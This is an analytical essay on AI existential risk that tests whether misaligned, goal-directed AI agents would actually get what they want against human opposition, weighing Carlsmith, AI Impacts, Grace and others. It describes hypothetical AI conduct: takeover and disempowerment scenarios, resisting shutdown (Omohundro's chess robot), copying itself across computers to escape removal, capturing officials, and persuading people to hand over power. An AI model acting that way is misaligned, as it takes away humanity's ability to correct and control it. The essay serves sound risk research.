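# Would powerful AI agents with misaligned goals achieve them? The argument, the evidence and the burden of proof

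## The claim and the argument it belongs to

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause an *existential catastrophe*, meaning either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed two influential arguments for taking this possibility seriously, one of which concerns AI systems that seek power to reach their goals.

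An argument of that kind has to get from an AI system with a bad goal to a world that turns out badly. *Will malign AI agents control the future?*, a wiki page by the research group AI Impacts, last edited in February 2023, makes that step in one sentence: "Powerful goal-oriented agents tend to achieve their goals." The preceding lines argue that some advanced AI systems will probably have goals, that the systems will be a powerful force in the world, and that the goals will probably be bad by human standards. AI Impacts thought this the most suggestive argument on the page, "though not watertight". It also held that the *burden of proof* (the rule for which side must supply evidence, how much, and what follows if it does not) is high, because the destruction of everything is a very implausible event. How likely the scenario looks therefore depends heavily on a reader's *prior* (the probability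 the reader gives a claim before considering the evidence in question) that some arbitrary risk is big enough to destroy the world.

### The argument in full

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the reasoning at length in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. They begin with two assumptions. Humanity at some point develops *superhuman AI*, which is AI at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks and much better at some. And nobody takes any further special action against the existential risk from it. The three authors do not predict such inaction. They describe the default case because they want to help people decide whether to make an effort, so their conclusion is about what happens without one. Three premises follow:

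1. If humanity develops superhuman AI, at least some of the systems are likely to be goal-directed.
2. If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction.
3. If the goals of most superhuman AI systems are bad, the future will very probably turn out badly.

A *goal-directed* system systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. This definition is broad enough to include humans, whose choices are often inconsistent, and systems without a single target, as long as they rank states of the world and push towards the higher-ranked ones. Achieving a goal is therefore a matter of degree. AI Impacts expects some superhuman systems to be goal-directed because goal-directed behaviour has economic value, because training may produce it unintentionally, and because, according to "coherence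 arguments", a system with some goal-directedness may acquire more over time.

The second premise is that the goals will be *misaligned*, meaning that people would not want the system to have them. Nobody has a description of human goals to give to a machine, harmful goals that are useful to somebody are easy to find, and developers do not know how to give a powerful system a specific goal. Even if all of this is true, it leaves open what would happen as a result.

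The third premise contains the *achievement step*, the claim that powerful goal-directed agents tend to achieve their goals, even against human opposition. AI Impacts supports this claim with two arguments, a fast branch and a slow branch, either of which would be enough.

In the fast scenario, a superhuman system rapidly destroys humanity because people oppose its goals and are therefore a threat to them. The system may already be intelligent enough to design very powerful technologies and carry out very sophisticated strategies, or it may become so through an *intelligence explosion*, a cycle of accelerating self-improvement. AI Impacts thinks this could happen if the system were radically more capable than humanity in general, or if minds only slightly more intelligent than humans in certain respects could obtain highly destructive technologies.

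In the slow branch of the argument, superhuman systems gradually come to control the future because their greater intelligence lets them gain power and resources more easily than people do, on average. This doesn't require an attack or victory over humanity in a single contest, but intelligence does have to outweigh everything else that helps an agent accumulate resources. AI Impacts lists whether it does among its own open questions.

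The third premise is weaker than the sentence from 2023. It holds if the AI systems achieve their goals, but also if they merely take control from people and bring about a future that nobody wants. A long war between AI systems in which none of them achieved its goals would count. AI Impacts nevertheless draws the stronger conclusion that the bad goals "will likely be achieved". The first premise is also only that *some* systems will be goal-directed, while the third starts from a world in which *most* superhuman systems have bad goals. If the dangerous systems were a minority, people might have the other superhuman systems on their side, and the third premise would not apply as it stands.

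AI Impacts compressed the achievement step still further in a four-line version from the same year, part of a list of ten arguments for existential risk. It claimed that highly competent systems will be the ones that people build or select, "and so gain the power to achieve their goals". That inference, marked only by the word "so", is the entire achievement step. Some other arguments on the list don't require a system to have a bad goal and then achieve it, so rejecting the achievement step doesn't answer them. The "second species" argument is that humans dominate other animals through superior cognitive and coordination abilities, so anything with better abilities would dominate humans. In "loss of control via inferiority", most decisions pass to AI systems because the systems make better decisions.

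### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives a longer version of the argument. It concerns systems less formidable than superhuman AI. They must outperform the best humans only on some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering, hacking and persuasion. They must also make and carry out plans using models of the world that represent the effects of gaining power over people with reasonable accuracy. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He uses *power* to mean, roughly, whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives.

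The premises concern the years up to 2070, and each assumes that the ones before it are true. The labels come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which disputes the argument. The last column gives the closest matching part of the three-premise version.

| Label | Premise | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible. | Assumption of superhuman AI |
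| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | Premise 1 |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | Premise 2 |
| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. | Premise 3 |
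| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | Premise 3 |
| Catastrophe | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | Conclusion |

*Disempowerment* is humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive. Carlsmith put the probability that every step of the argument holds at about 5 percent in 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later.

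Carlsmith splits the achievement step into two parts. Power-Seeking is mainly about what the systems attempt, although its trillion-dollar threshold already requires considerable success. Disempowerment is about whether the attempts succeed on the largest scale. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also makes a separate claim for each part. Neither part requires any system to reach its final goal. In Carlsmith's version, the systems need only gain the power they seek as a means to it.

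Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial". A laboratory that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down, but a system that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to remove. Success depends on both the system's capability and the strength of the constraints and opposition it faces. It is therefore a matter of *relative power*, an agent's ability to get its way against those who oppose it, which differs from its skill at tasks that nobody is trying to stop.

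The agents face different opposition in the two versions. AI Impacts assumes that people take no special precautions. Carlsmith does not, and asks whether people who had seen early failures would recall products, pass laws or ban some kinds of system, and whether this would be enough. The step is harder to establish in Carlsmith's version because the agents have to prevail against a society that may have had warnings.

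Carlsmith allows that misaligned AI agents could prevail in a *multipolar* world, where many AI systems are powerful and none is dominant. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human being or institution rules the Earth.

### Where the idea came from

Parts of the argument are more than seventy years old. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should expect the machines "to take control".

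I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, supplied a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). Good wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Whether it led to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good is remembered mostly for a later paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and its remark that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make. As Gizmodo noted, people who quote the remark often drop its final condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also tend to leave out the paper's first sentence, in which Good makes human survival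 depend on building the machine early. In the 1959 passage, Good makes the outcome depend on the machines' aims but does not ask whether the machines would be able to achieve them.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper first posted in 2007, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will tend to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers explicitly counteract the tendency. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. Omohundro argued that the robot would resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess, and would try to steal resources that let it play more. Most of the lecture is about motives, but Omohundro also predicted that such systems would succeed in improving themselves, calling it "a hopeless task" to hold them back because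 they would treat every barrier as a problem to solve.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, generalised the point about motives in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that some means, such as power and survival, serve a wide range of final goals. He wrote that attaining these means would increase the chances that an agent realises its goal, but an increased chance can still be small. He made the claim about control only for an agent in a position to become the first superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's), which might obtain "a decisive advantage" and shape the future according to its preferences. An agent competing with others of similar power might act quite differently, for strategic reasons that Bostrom said nobody fully understood.

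Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) named this a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term still in use, and defined it as a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow "complete world domination". An AI with such an advantage could take over by definition, so the open question is whether any AI would get one. Later writers have found this standard hard to apply. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an undated essay, replaces it with an easier test, which is whether an actor is able, and plausibly willing, to stop every rival from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own.

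### Three outcomes that come apart

"The AI wins" can mean that an AI system achieves its goal, that humanity loses control, or that everyone dies. An example from AI Impacts helps distinguish these meanings. In it, an advanced AI's sole objective is to increase a company's revenue. The AI might be very valuable to the company for a time, but it might also do society great harm if it gathered resources and power with no regard for ethics beyond obeying the laws that were still too expensive to break.

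Suppose the AI triples the company's revenue through fake reviews, tax loopholes and price-fixing. Customers complain and regulators sue, but the AI outmanoeuvres them for some years. It has achieved a misaligned goal against human opposition, but humanity is still in charge, because a parliament can change the law and a court can order the company to switch the system off.

Suppose instead that the AI treats parliaments and courts as threats to future revenue. It gains enough control over payment networks, electricity supplies and key officials that nobody can switch it off or overrule it. If this lasts, humanity is disempowered, even though everyone may still be alive. The AI has a reason to keep people alive, because its revenue depends on having customers.

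*Extinction*, the death of every human being, requires a further development. Automated firms might come to buy from one another, so that revenue rises without human customers and the AI gains more by removing people than by tolerating them. Whether this happens depends on what the AI counts as revenue and what people could still do to obstruct it, as well as on its power.

An AI could also cause mass death without achieving its goals. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, describes AI systems that attack early, despite slim chances of success, because each expects a rival to move first if it waits. Such a system needs only what Sotala calls a *major strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to threaten a catastrophe that kills ten million or more people. The revenue-seeking AI, for example, might try to deter a shutdown with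 a biological weapon, lose control of the weapon, and kill so many of its own customers that its revenue collapses.

People might also bargain with a misaligned AI system, an outcome between a profitable nuisance and full disempowerment. Carlsmith considers a system with so many backup copies that people could destroy it only by shutting down the internet or every existing computer. They might decide to share power with it instead. Carlsmith thinks the situation would already be dire by then, and doubts the arrangement would last, since a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase its share of power.

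Carlsmith gives Catastrophe its own premise because even permanent disempowerment is not an existential catastrophe by definition. Someone who expected the AI systems to create a good future would count the loss as smaller. Carlsmith is sceptical of one common reason for that hope, that intelligent systems converge on the right objectives because those objectives are right. But he allows that people might one day choose to share power with AI systems and be correct to do so. The worry is about systems that take that choice away. If a population lived comfortably under the revenue-seeking AI but could never change course, it would have lost control permanently. Whether it had also lost most of its potential would depend on what the AI left it free to do.

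## Whether achieving goals is part of what "powerful" means

"Powerful goal-oriented agents tend to achieve their goals" can be a definition or a prediction, just as "the strongest army wins" can. If the strongest army is simply whichever one wins, the sentence is true but doesn't help a general predict next week's battle. If it is the army with the most soldiers, the sentence is informative, and a single battle can be evidence against it.

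If "powerful" means able to achieve one's goals, nobody can dispute that a powerful AI would achieve its goals. But this step then adds nothing to the argument, because anyone who calls a future AI powerful has already claimed that it will achieve its goals. The open question becomes whether such an AI will exist.

If "powerful" instead means good at cognitive tasks such as programming, planning and forecasting, the achievement step is a claim about the world. It holds only if skill at these tasks usually leads to achieving goals, even when people try to prevent it. It could be false even of a system that beat every human on every test.

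AI Impacts mostly treats the claim as empirical. Its *Scenario*, a short outline of how malign agents might come to control the future, describes systems that each outperform people at many kinds of economically valuable work, including strategic decision-making. It then adds, as a separate step, that this superior performance lets them take control. In its longer statement of the argument, AI Impacts calls the matter "a quantitative question, not an analytical one", which depends on factors such as how much smarter the systems are than everyone else and how few resources they need to cause destruction.

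The two meanings of "powerful" are most misleading when an argument uses both. A forecaster might predict from test results that AI will outperform people at nearly every task, and call such systems powerful for that reason. The forecaster might then conclude that these systems will achieve their goals because that is what "powerful" means, even though the test results support only the claim about tasks.

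### Intelligence as the achievement of goals

Replacing "powerful" with "intelligent" doesn't remove the problem, because one well-known definition of intelligence already contains goal achievement. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed many expert definitions into one: intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or guessing coin tosses. The agent's score is:

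Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter represent as a rule for choosing actions in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that have computable rules and never pay out a total reward above 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
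- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 30 bits has a weight of about one billionth.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It gets a lot of reward in the chess environment, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else, so its universal intelligence is very low. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, even though Deep Blue would beat it at chess.

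A high score therefore does not guarantee that an agent would win a particular contest. Legg and Hutter claim only that a very intelligent agent must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. An environment full of capable, organised opponents takes a long program to describe, so it counts for very little in the score. If 30 bits were enough to describe it, an agent that failed there completely would lose at most a billionth of a point, and a world with governments, armies and rival AI systems would presumably need a far longer program. Success almost everywhere else suggests that the agent may well succeed there too, but the definition does not require it.

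Legg and Hutter also use a story to separate intelligence from success. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Players who answer yes get the note, and players who answer no lose it. By the thirteenth round any intelligent player is answering yes every time, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter judge intelligence by whether an agent chooses the actions most likely to succeed given what it knows. An AI system that misjudged a hidden human defence could fail in the same way as the intelligent player.

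AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, has the highest possible score. Hutter proved that its performance becomes optimal in every environment where a general agent can manage this. But "optimal" means the best result available in that environment, which may be a poor one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describes a superintelligence as a system more cognitively capable than large organisations of people, but adds that it would not be omnipotent. It might still be unable to cure ageing, for example.

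The score depends on how the environments are weighted. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects giving simple ones more weight. Giving more weight to environments with opponents would make the score more informative about conflict, but the score would then also depend on who the opponents were. For this reason, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, call performance among other agents a relative property. They add that an environment generated at random from the formal definition will almost never contain any social behaviour.

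### Two agents that each succeed 90 percent of the time

Suppose a room has 100 switches. Agent A's goal is to have them all on, and agent B's goal is to have them all off. Each manages 90 when alone in the room. If both act at once, they can't both manage 90, because every switch ends up either on or off and their successes add up to 100. If they are evenly matched, each gets 50. If A gets 90 and B gets 10, their identical records when alone don't explain the difference, which might arise because A is faster, or because A reached the room first and locked the door.

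The loss is smaller if the agents conflict less. Suppose each agent has 100 goals, of which 80 don't affect the other agent and 20 conflict directly with the other agent's goals. Each achieves 72 of the 80 separate goals and, if they are evenly matched, 10 of the 20 contested ones, for a total of 82. A misaligned AI could achieve most of its goals without defeating anyone if only a few of them conflicted with human goals.

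The success rates that researchers measure for AI agents on unopposed tasks are the same kind of figure as the 90 percent. Humanity is also a powerful goal-directed agent, or at least a large collection of them. If such agents tend to achieve their goals, that is as much a reason to expect people to keep control as to expect an AI to take it. The claim gives more reason to expect the AI to win only if it is about agents more powerful than their opponents, and someone then has to show that the AI would be more powerful than its opponents.

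Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) ran a small experiment of this sort in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*. They tested six programs in worlds of nine cells, where one moving character left positive rewards behind it and another left negative ones. Tested alone, a program that could foresee the good character's next move did very well, a simpler follower averaged a little over 0.5, and a random program averaged 0. Three learning algorithms came close to the follower after 10,000 steps. When all six programs had to share the rewards in one world, the two best scored lower than they had alone, the random one fell below 0, and the learning algorithms did about as badly as the random one.

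Competition for a limited reward explains only part of this. When the researchers removed the two best programs, the learning algorithms still failed to reach 0.02 in 10,000 steps, because each additional agent multiplied the number of situations they had to tell apart. These algorithms were primitive, so their poor results are weak evidence about modern systems, but the limit on total reward applies to agents of any ability.

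Even ideal learners can fail to achieve their goals. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies players who start out knowing neither the game nor one another's strategies. It proves that players who learn in a certain way converge to an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium each wins half the time, so even players who have learned everything there is to learn lose half their games. If a game's rules or starting positions favour one side, the equilibrium does too.

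### General and instrumental intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce it to two premises: the *singularity claim*, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the first is true of general intelligence, which is the human kind in greater quantity, and the second is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If they are right, the premises can't be combined and the argument is invalid.

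Müller and Cannon's case depends on what they call frames, the range of things a system treats as relevant. A program that plays the board game Go considers only moves on the board. To threaten humanity, it would have to look beyond the board and work out, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a system that can widen its frame this far would stop before realising that some things matter more than winning at Go.

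Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because all intelligence serves some goal. A superintelligent Go player could consider the idea that killing everyone has negative utility, but if "utility" means games won, it would judge the idea false.

Reflection usually wouldn't change the AI's goal either. A system built to make paperclips might ask whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by its present standard, the number of paperclips, and keeping the old goal would nearly always produce more. Häggström allows for odd exceptions, such as a stronger AI that offers a huge number of paperclips in return for the change. He also accepts that most of his reasoning fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent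 agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical of this combination but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that his appeal to stable final goals is somewhat circular.

Häggström has the better case on the charge of invalidity. A con artist may understand a victim's feelings well and still want the money, so a wide frame doesn't by itself bring better goals. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes revise their goals after reflection, but this would remove the danger only if AI systems did it reliably and arrived at goals that are safe for people. They themselves say that there are some arguments for human extinction being the best ethical outcome, although they don't advocate it. Häggström's reply is weaker for a system with no single settled standard. Training might leave an AI with several conflicting tendencies, much like a person's,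 and reflection could then change the balance between them in a direction that neither paper gives us a way to predict.

Neither side examines the claim that the AI "would be out of human control", which is the part of the singularity claim that matters most for the achievement step. Müller and Cannon say only, in its support, that it is hard to control entities more intelligent than humans. Häggström writes that a sufficiently high level of instrumental intelligence is just what a paperclip maximiser needs, because such intelligence is by definition good at achieving goals. That is true, but it doesn't establish how high the level must be for an AI to succeed when eight billion people oppose it. Müller and Cannon also concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, so even on their view a system that never questions its goal may be dangerous.

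### Success as part of being goal-directed

Some definitions of "goal-directed" also include success. When Grace (2022) listed gaps in the risk argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, defenders of the argument answered with a purely behavioural definition, under which a system is goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective will be achieved. Other behavioural definitions require less. *Loss of control*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, requires only that a system behave as though it were pursuing an objective, by representing an outcome, planning for it and adapting when it meets obstacles, so a system that always failed could still qualify.

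The stronger definition has several advantages. We can apply it without finding out whether an AI has desires or an internal utility function. It also makes clear why people would build such systems, since people want results. And it covers an AI that only gives advice. If people carry out its plans and the objective is reliably achieved, the AI and the people together count as a goal-directed system.

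But reliability depends on the conditions. A thermostat fairly reliably keeps a room at 20 degrees until somebody takes it off the wall. A system that reliably delivers parcels is goal-directed with respect to parcels, but its delivery record is no evidence that it could stop its owners from switching it off. The definition also leaves out unsuccessful attempts. If an AI tried to escape from a laboratory every week and the staff caught it every time, it would not be goal-directed with respect to escaping under this definition, although most people would want to know about the attempts.

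If a system counts as powerful only when it reliably achieves some objective, then it is true by definition that a powerful system will achieve that objective. Defenders of the argument must still show that people will build systems that reliably achieve harmful objectives against determined opposition. The defenders who proposed this definition accept that, and argue that people will keep building more capable systems until some can disempower humanity.

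## How large an advantage over humanity an AI would need

An agent's relative power depends not only on its skill at thinking but also on numbers, money, machinery, a head start and other people's willingness to cooperate. In a 2022 list of objections, Grace complained that the risk argument treats skill at thinking as if it determined all the others. By "superhuman" Grace meant only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so several of the objections concern systems just above that level. These objections are weaker against systems far above it, and much of the dispute is about how large an advantage an AI would need.

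### Knowledge and cooperation

Grace argues that people are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from other people's intelligence, the objects they left behind, and the banks and messaging systems that let millions of strangers coordinate. An AI only as smart as a human, without access to any of this, would do little better than Alice.

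But an AI can read much of what people have written, and Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at both absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating. The objection still holds for tasks that need a very large amount of work. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, and having John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, on the project didn't drastically shorten it. If a new weapon takes an effort of that size, a system somewhat cleverer than one scientist falls short by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

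One reply to this objection is that many AI systems could work together. Suppose the project took 100,000 people three years, or 300,000 person-years. One AI doing the work of ten scientists would need 30,000 years. A hundred thousand copies would need less than four months if thinking were the only thing that took time, but building factories and refining uranium would make the real saving smaller. The objection is therefore a good argument against takeover by a single, slightly superhuman system, but not against takeover by a large population of cooperating copies.

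### People with AI tools

Grace also argued that AI agents should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools. An AI agent that made pictures in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who had image generators. If people always have tools that can do what AI agents can do, the agents may never gain an overwhelming lead at the tasks that matter.

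Grace lists three ways in which an agent might still have an advantage over people with tools. Developers may be unable to train an equivalent tool without producing an agent. An agent can fit every step of a long task to the final goal. And a built-in skill is quicker to use than a separate tool, just as mental arithmetic is quicker than finding a calculator. This third advantage matters mostly for small, rapid tasks, since anyone making a large financial decision has time to use a calculator. Grace thought people with tools would be competitive on big one-off projects such as advanced science, while agents would do better where situations changed quickly. A struggle for control could involve both kinds of task.

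A reader of Grace's post replied that if an AI is better than a person, two AIs working together must be better than a person working with one AI, and would also communicate faster. This follows only if the person contributes nothing the second AI lacks. People currently contribute legal authority, physical access and other people's trust, none of which depends on being clever.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes a later and broader version of the tools objection. It expects AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, because adoption is slower than invention, and control to stay mainly with people and organisations. In reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will make any estimate of AI's limits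 irrelevant. If so, the systems inside the loop could be far ahead of the tools everyone else was using, and people would keep up only if the improvements reached them quickly.

The distinction between tools and agents has also become less clear since 2022. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes one agent to which OpenAI employees delegate well-defined programming jobs and another, Anthropic's Claude Code, that can work for several hours through thousands of steps. When people's best tools are agents, those tools strengthen people only as long as the agents act on their behalf. The objection then depends on some AI systems being trustworthy, which the premise about misaligned goals puts in doubt.

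### Room above human performance

No machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. Grace calls the room for improvement above human performance *headroom*, and describes three kinds of task that have little of it: those where people are already close to the best possible result, those where people already have most of the value, as with forks, which better design could hardly improve, and those where further progress quickly becomes intractable, such as predicting a chaotic system far in advance. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but calls it an open question.

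Contests are a special case in which extra skill never stops being useful, because a slightly better player can win every time. But both sides can become more skilled. In one of Grace's scenarios, incredible AI prosecutors face incredible AI defence lawyers, and everything stays as it was.

Defenders of the risk argument answered that it requires headroom above human performance only in the task of taking over the world. They thought it very clear that there is plenty, but gave no further argument. They are right that the example of forks is irrelevant. But a takeover would consist of many tasks, and a plan succeeds no more often than its least reliable necessary step. If nine steps are certain to work and the tenth depends on a political reaction that even the best forecaster predicts correctly only half the time, the plan works at most half the time. A capable planner would look for a plan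 without such a step, and nobody has shown whether one exists.

### Property, rights and trust

Most people get what they want by selling their work and buying a small piece of what everyone else produces. Grace pointed out that an AI in the same economy would usually receive no wages, because its owners would keep the proceeds. It might also have no right to own property, make contracts or vote. Because people can't check its values, they would have reason to distrust it, and might give an important job to a less capable but more predictable combination of people and simpler software. The AI's intelligence would have to outweigh all these handicaps. Grace knew of no reason to assume that it would, and thought the record of clever animals and clever people suggested otherwise.

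Some of the handicaps look temporary. If AI systems came to run their own companies, they would need to trust only one another. Grace also describes ways around the handicaps. An AI employed to write advertisements might word them to slightly advance its own aims, and persuasive systems might convince people to hand over power by claiming to be an oppressed minority.

The simplest form of the objection, that AI systems lack access to the economy, has weakened since 2022. An agent that works inside its employer's computer systems can use the employer's property without owning any. This access is less secure than ownership because the employer can withdraw it, but only if the employer notices the misuse and can manage without the agent.

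### What people can still withhold

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a mathematical account of what it means to be able to manage without somebody. Humanity and a population of AI systems divide one unit of resources between them. Suppose that the AI doesn't care about people at all. Whether it would still agree to leave them as well off as they were before AI depends on three quantities:

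- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help.
- x is the share of resources that people need in order to be as well off as before.
- γ is the damage that people could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output.

An agreement that the AI prefers to a breakdown, and that leaves people better off than before, can exist only if

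x < 1 − θ + γ

The AI would lose 1 − θ if people stopped helping it and γ if they fought it. Suppose AI makes resources so much more productive that people need only a fifth of them, so x is 0.2. An AI that is 70 percent independent would give up as much as 0.3 to keep human help, which is more than people need. An AI that is 90 percent independent would give up only 0.1, so people would get what they need only if they could also destroy more than a tenth of its output.

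The AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition. An AI that becomes a thousand times more productive also gains a thousand times more from human help, if its degree of independence stays the same. So people keep some bargaining power as long as the AI needs them, however great its lead. Capability does matter indirectly, through γ. If people can do a fixed amount of damage worth 30 percent of the AI's output, and that output grows tenfold, the same damage is worth only 3 percent of it.

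Mohseni assumes without proof that AI becomes more independent of people as it becomes more capable. Full independence would require AI that can do all human work and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing, and new tasks for people might keep appearing in the meantime. But meeting the condition doesn't guarantee people a good bargain. An AI with a very strong bargaining position would pay them just enough to keep them working, which might be less than they had before. If several groups could supply the same thing, they would undercut one another until each got no more than it would have after a breakdown. Leverage would therefore belong to a group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, and everyone else would depend on how that group treated them.

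Mohseni's standard is welfare, so an AI could fail to meet it without disempowering anyone. If the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, they could lose all their leverage and be no worse off.

### How much AI labour serves bad goals

Grace wrote that AI systems with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems together as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. Where a real case falls between these depends on the total amount of AI thinking and how much of it is directed at gaining power.

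Suppose AI systems do as much thinking as a billion workers. Suppose also that half of that work is goal-directed, a tenth of the goal-directed work serves the systems' own goals, and a tenth of that goes into gaining power. The work spent on gaining power would then equal that of five million full-time conspirators. That is a very large conspiracy, but it would face a much larger workforce of people and of AI systems doing what their owners wanted.

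In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that AI systems with roughly human skills could defeat humanity if there were as many of them as people. He used "defeat" to mean that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Developers could reach such numbers quickly, since the servers used to train one system could then run up to hundreds of millions of copies of it for a year. The argument is explicitly about AI systems that are trying to defeat humanity, so it does not show that AI systems would be hostile.

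Copying also undermines the calculation about the five million, which assumes that each system's goals are independent of the others'. If nearly all AI labour comes from copies of one model, those copies will either all have good goals or all have bad ones. If the chance of bad goals is one in ten, the average amount of labour spent on gaining power is unchanged, but the actual amount has a nine-in-ten chance of being zero and a one-in-ten chance of being equivalent to fifty million workers.

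Of the objections from 2022, the one that assumed AI labour would be scarce has held up worst. Grace imagined that new AI thinking might be a tiny fraction of all thinking at first, and that people would have decades to get used to small power grabs. Companies now run many agents in parallel on long jobs, and an extra copy costs only the computing it uses. Grace also asked how much of this labour goes towards increasing the systems' own power. That question is still open, and it matters more when labour is abundant.

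### Whether some system eventually crosses the threshold

Defenders of the risk argument have answered objections about slightly superhuman AI by saying that people will go on to build more capable systems. Some things people want, such as an end to all disease, are extremely difficult to achieve. Competition makes other goals harder over time. If one party wins elections with an AI that places advertisements, its opponents need an AI that can beat it. Eventually people will want things that are harder to achieve than disempowering humanity, and a system that can achieve them will be dangerous if its goals are bad. On this view, Grace's objections show at most that the danger will arrive later.

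The reply ranks all tasks on a single scale of difficulty, but skill at a task that nobody opposes, such as curing a disease, may not be enough in a conflict. Still, a system able to end all disease would probably have some skills that are useful in a conflict. The defenders accepted that people wouldn't knowingly build something disastrous, but doubted that they would discover the danger in time through trial and error. Safety methods might work well up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly, or the harm might be too gradual for anyone to notice.

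A critic then raised a different problem with the reply. The critic accepted that a sufficiently capable AI could take over the world of 2022, but argued that by the time anyone builds one, people will have more experience of controlling AI and may have other AI systems on their side. The critic compared AI systems to soldiers, whose weapons have become vastly more powerful over the centuries. No single soldier can conquer the world, because other people have those weapons too.

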